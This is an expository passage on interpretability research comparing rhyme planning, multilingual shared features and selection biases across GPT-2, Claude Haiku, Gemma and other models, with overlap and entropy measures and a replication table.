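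In Gemma, the rhyme was traced to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that attend from the line break to the last word of the first line. Patching the route through all five switched the rhyme in 57% of completions, compared with 63% when everything at the line break was replaced in the best single layer. Patching only the top one, two or three had almost no effect, as one would expect if several heads do overlapping work. The Haiku graph could not have shown this step because attention was frozen when it was built. At least in Gemma, the plan seems to depend on a familiar kind of head, one that fetches information from an earlier word, in a place no GPT-2 study had examined.

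### Features shared between languages

The other mechanism involves features that are active across several languages. Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt about the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the groups they labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, though only 10 remained in all three graphs after pruning.

The researchers could also change the operation and the word it applied to, each separately from the output language. Replacing the "antonym" features with "synonym" features made Haiku give a synonym in the language of the prompt, although both sets of features came from English prompts. Replacing the size features on "small" with heat features from "hot" produced the opposite of "hot", again in the prompt's language. The synonym swap needed unnaturally strong steering, but it began to work at roughly four times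 normal strength in all three languages.

To check beyond one prompt, they collected paragraphs on many topics with French and Chinese translations. For each layer they recorded every feature that was active anywhere in a paragraph and calculated

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version

In an invented example, a paragraph that activates 300 features in English and 280 in French, with 200 in common, has an overlap of 200 / 380, or 53%. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Overlap was low in the first and last layers, which deal with particular words, and higher in the middle layers. It was also higher in Haiku than in a smaller model, particularly between Chinese and the two Latin-alphabet languages.

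An overlap of 100% is not a realistic ceiling. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) applied the same measure to the open model Gemma-3 27B and found an average of 0.63 for paraphrases within one language and 0.50 for the same sentence in Serbian and Russian. Translation therefore changed the active features only somewhat more than rewording did, at least for these two related languages, which share a script.

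The Haiku comparison covers only two model sizes, and the models probably differ in more than size. Their transcoders may also divide concepts differently. If a transcoder has separate features for "large" in French and Chinese, the measured overlap falls even when the model processes both words the same way.

Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, provide the evidence most relevant to GPT-2. They trained models with GPT-2's general design, 12 layers and about 178 million parameters on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, and varied the share of English from 90% to 20%. They then trained CLTs on these models, as Anthropic had on Haiku. Their score for a feature measures how evenly it is active across the five languages:

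score = −(1 / log 5) × Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the feature's active sequences that are in a given language, and the sum runs over all five languages. A feature active only in French scores 0, one active equally in only two languages scores 0.43, and one active equally in all five scores 1.

In every mixture the score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell towards the output, as overlap did in Haiku. A model trained on no English showed the same pattern, with a peak in layers 5 and 6. The score doesn't compare translations, so a feature for punctuation could score as highly as one for a shared meaning. But the attribution graphs also contained multilingual groups of features in the middle layers, including in the graphs for prompts about opposites.

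A model of roughly GPT-2's size can develop features shared across languages if its training text has several languages. GPT-2 small learned mainly from English text, so its training data is a more likely reason for the gap than its size. There may still be a minimum depth, since the pattern was absent from a four-layer model, but Harrasse and colleagues trained that model on translated children's stories, so its text differed as well as its depth.

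Overlap between languages can also increase with training. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that the ten most influential features of BLOOM-1B, a multilingual open model, overlapped more across languages as training progressed, and that the overlap was higher between languages that share a script. Because BLOOM-1B's size stayed constant, part of Haiku's advantage over the smaller model may come from longer training or more varied text.

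### How the choice of prompts shaped both lists

The GPT-2 researchers needed tasks with one right next token that GPT-2 small could already predict, which almost rules out planning. A logit difference compares candidates for the next token, but the influence of the "rabbit" features on the words before the rhyme is visible only if someone traces why Haiku wrote "like". GPT-2 small would have been a poor subject for a study of rhyme. Even Qwen-3 0.6B, which is about five times as large, failed to rhyme when it followed "Two hearts entwined where vows take root" with "And where the stars are born, they sing." The GPT-2 researchers also used only English prompts, so they could not have found features shared between languages.

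Some mechanisms were missing from the early GPT-2 studies because nobody had tested for them. Those studies didn't cover antonyms, for example, but Draye and colleagues later found an antonym mechanism in GPT-2 small.

The Haiku examples have a different bias, since Lindsey and colleagues published their successes. They also note that a large share of the active features on any prompt do "boring" work, such as detecting that the text is about mathematics. Ordinary mechanisms that Haiku shares with GPT-2 are therefore less likely than surprising ones to appear in the published diagrams.

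Selection is less of a problem where researchers applied one method to models of several sizes:

| Mechanism | Models compared with one method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing "an" or "is" to suit a later word | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | partial at 4B, reliable on both tasks at 14B |
| Rhyme information used at the line break | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | only in Gemma-3 27B |
| Features shared between languages | 4-layer and 12-layer models, Llama-3.2 1B | present in all but the 4-layer model |
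| A specific end word that shapes a whole line of verse | none | traced through features only in Haiku |
| Separate swaps of operation, word and language | none | Haiku only |

The "rabbit" result, the most striking of the Haiku cases, is among the least replicated. Hanna and Ameisen used much the same method on Qwen-3 and found that planning several tokens ahead was rare even at 14 billion parameters. Gemma-3 27B is a better candidate for replication, since it uses the line break and sparse autoencoders already exist for all its layers. Ma and Rui's patching shows that the line break determines the rhyme in Gemma, but it doesn't show whether the model has already selected a particular word.
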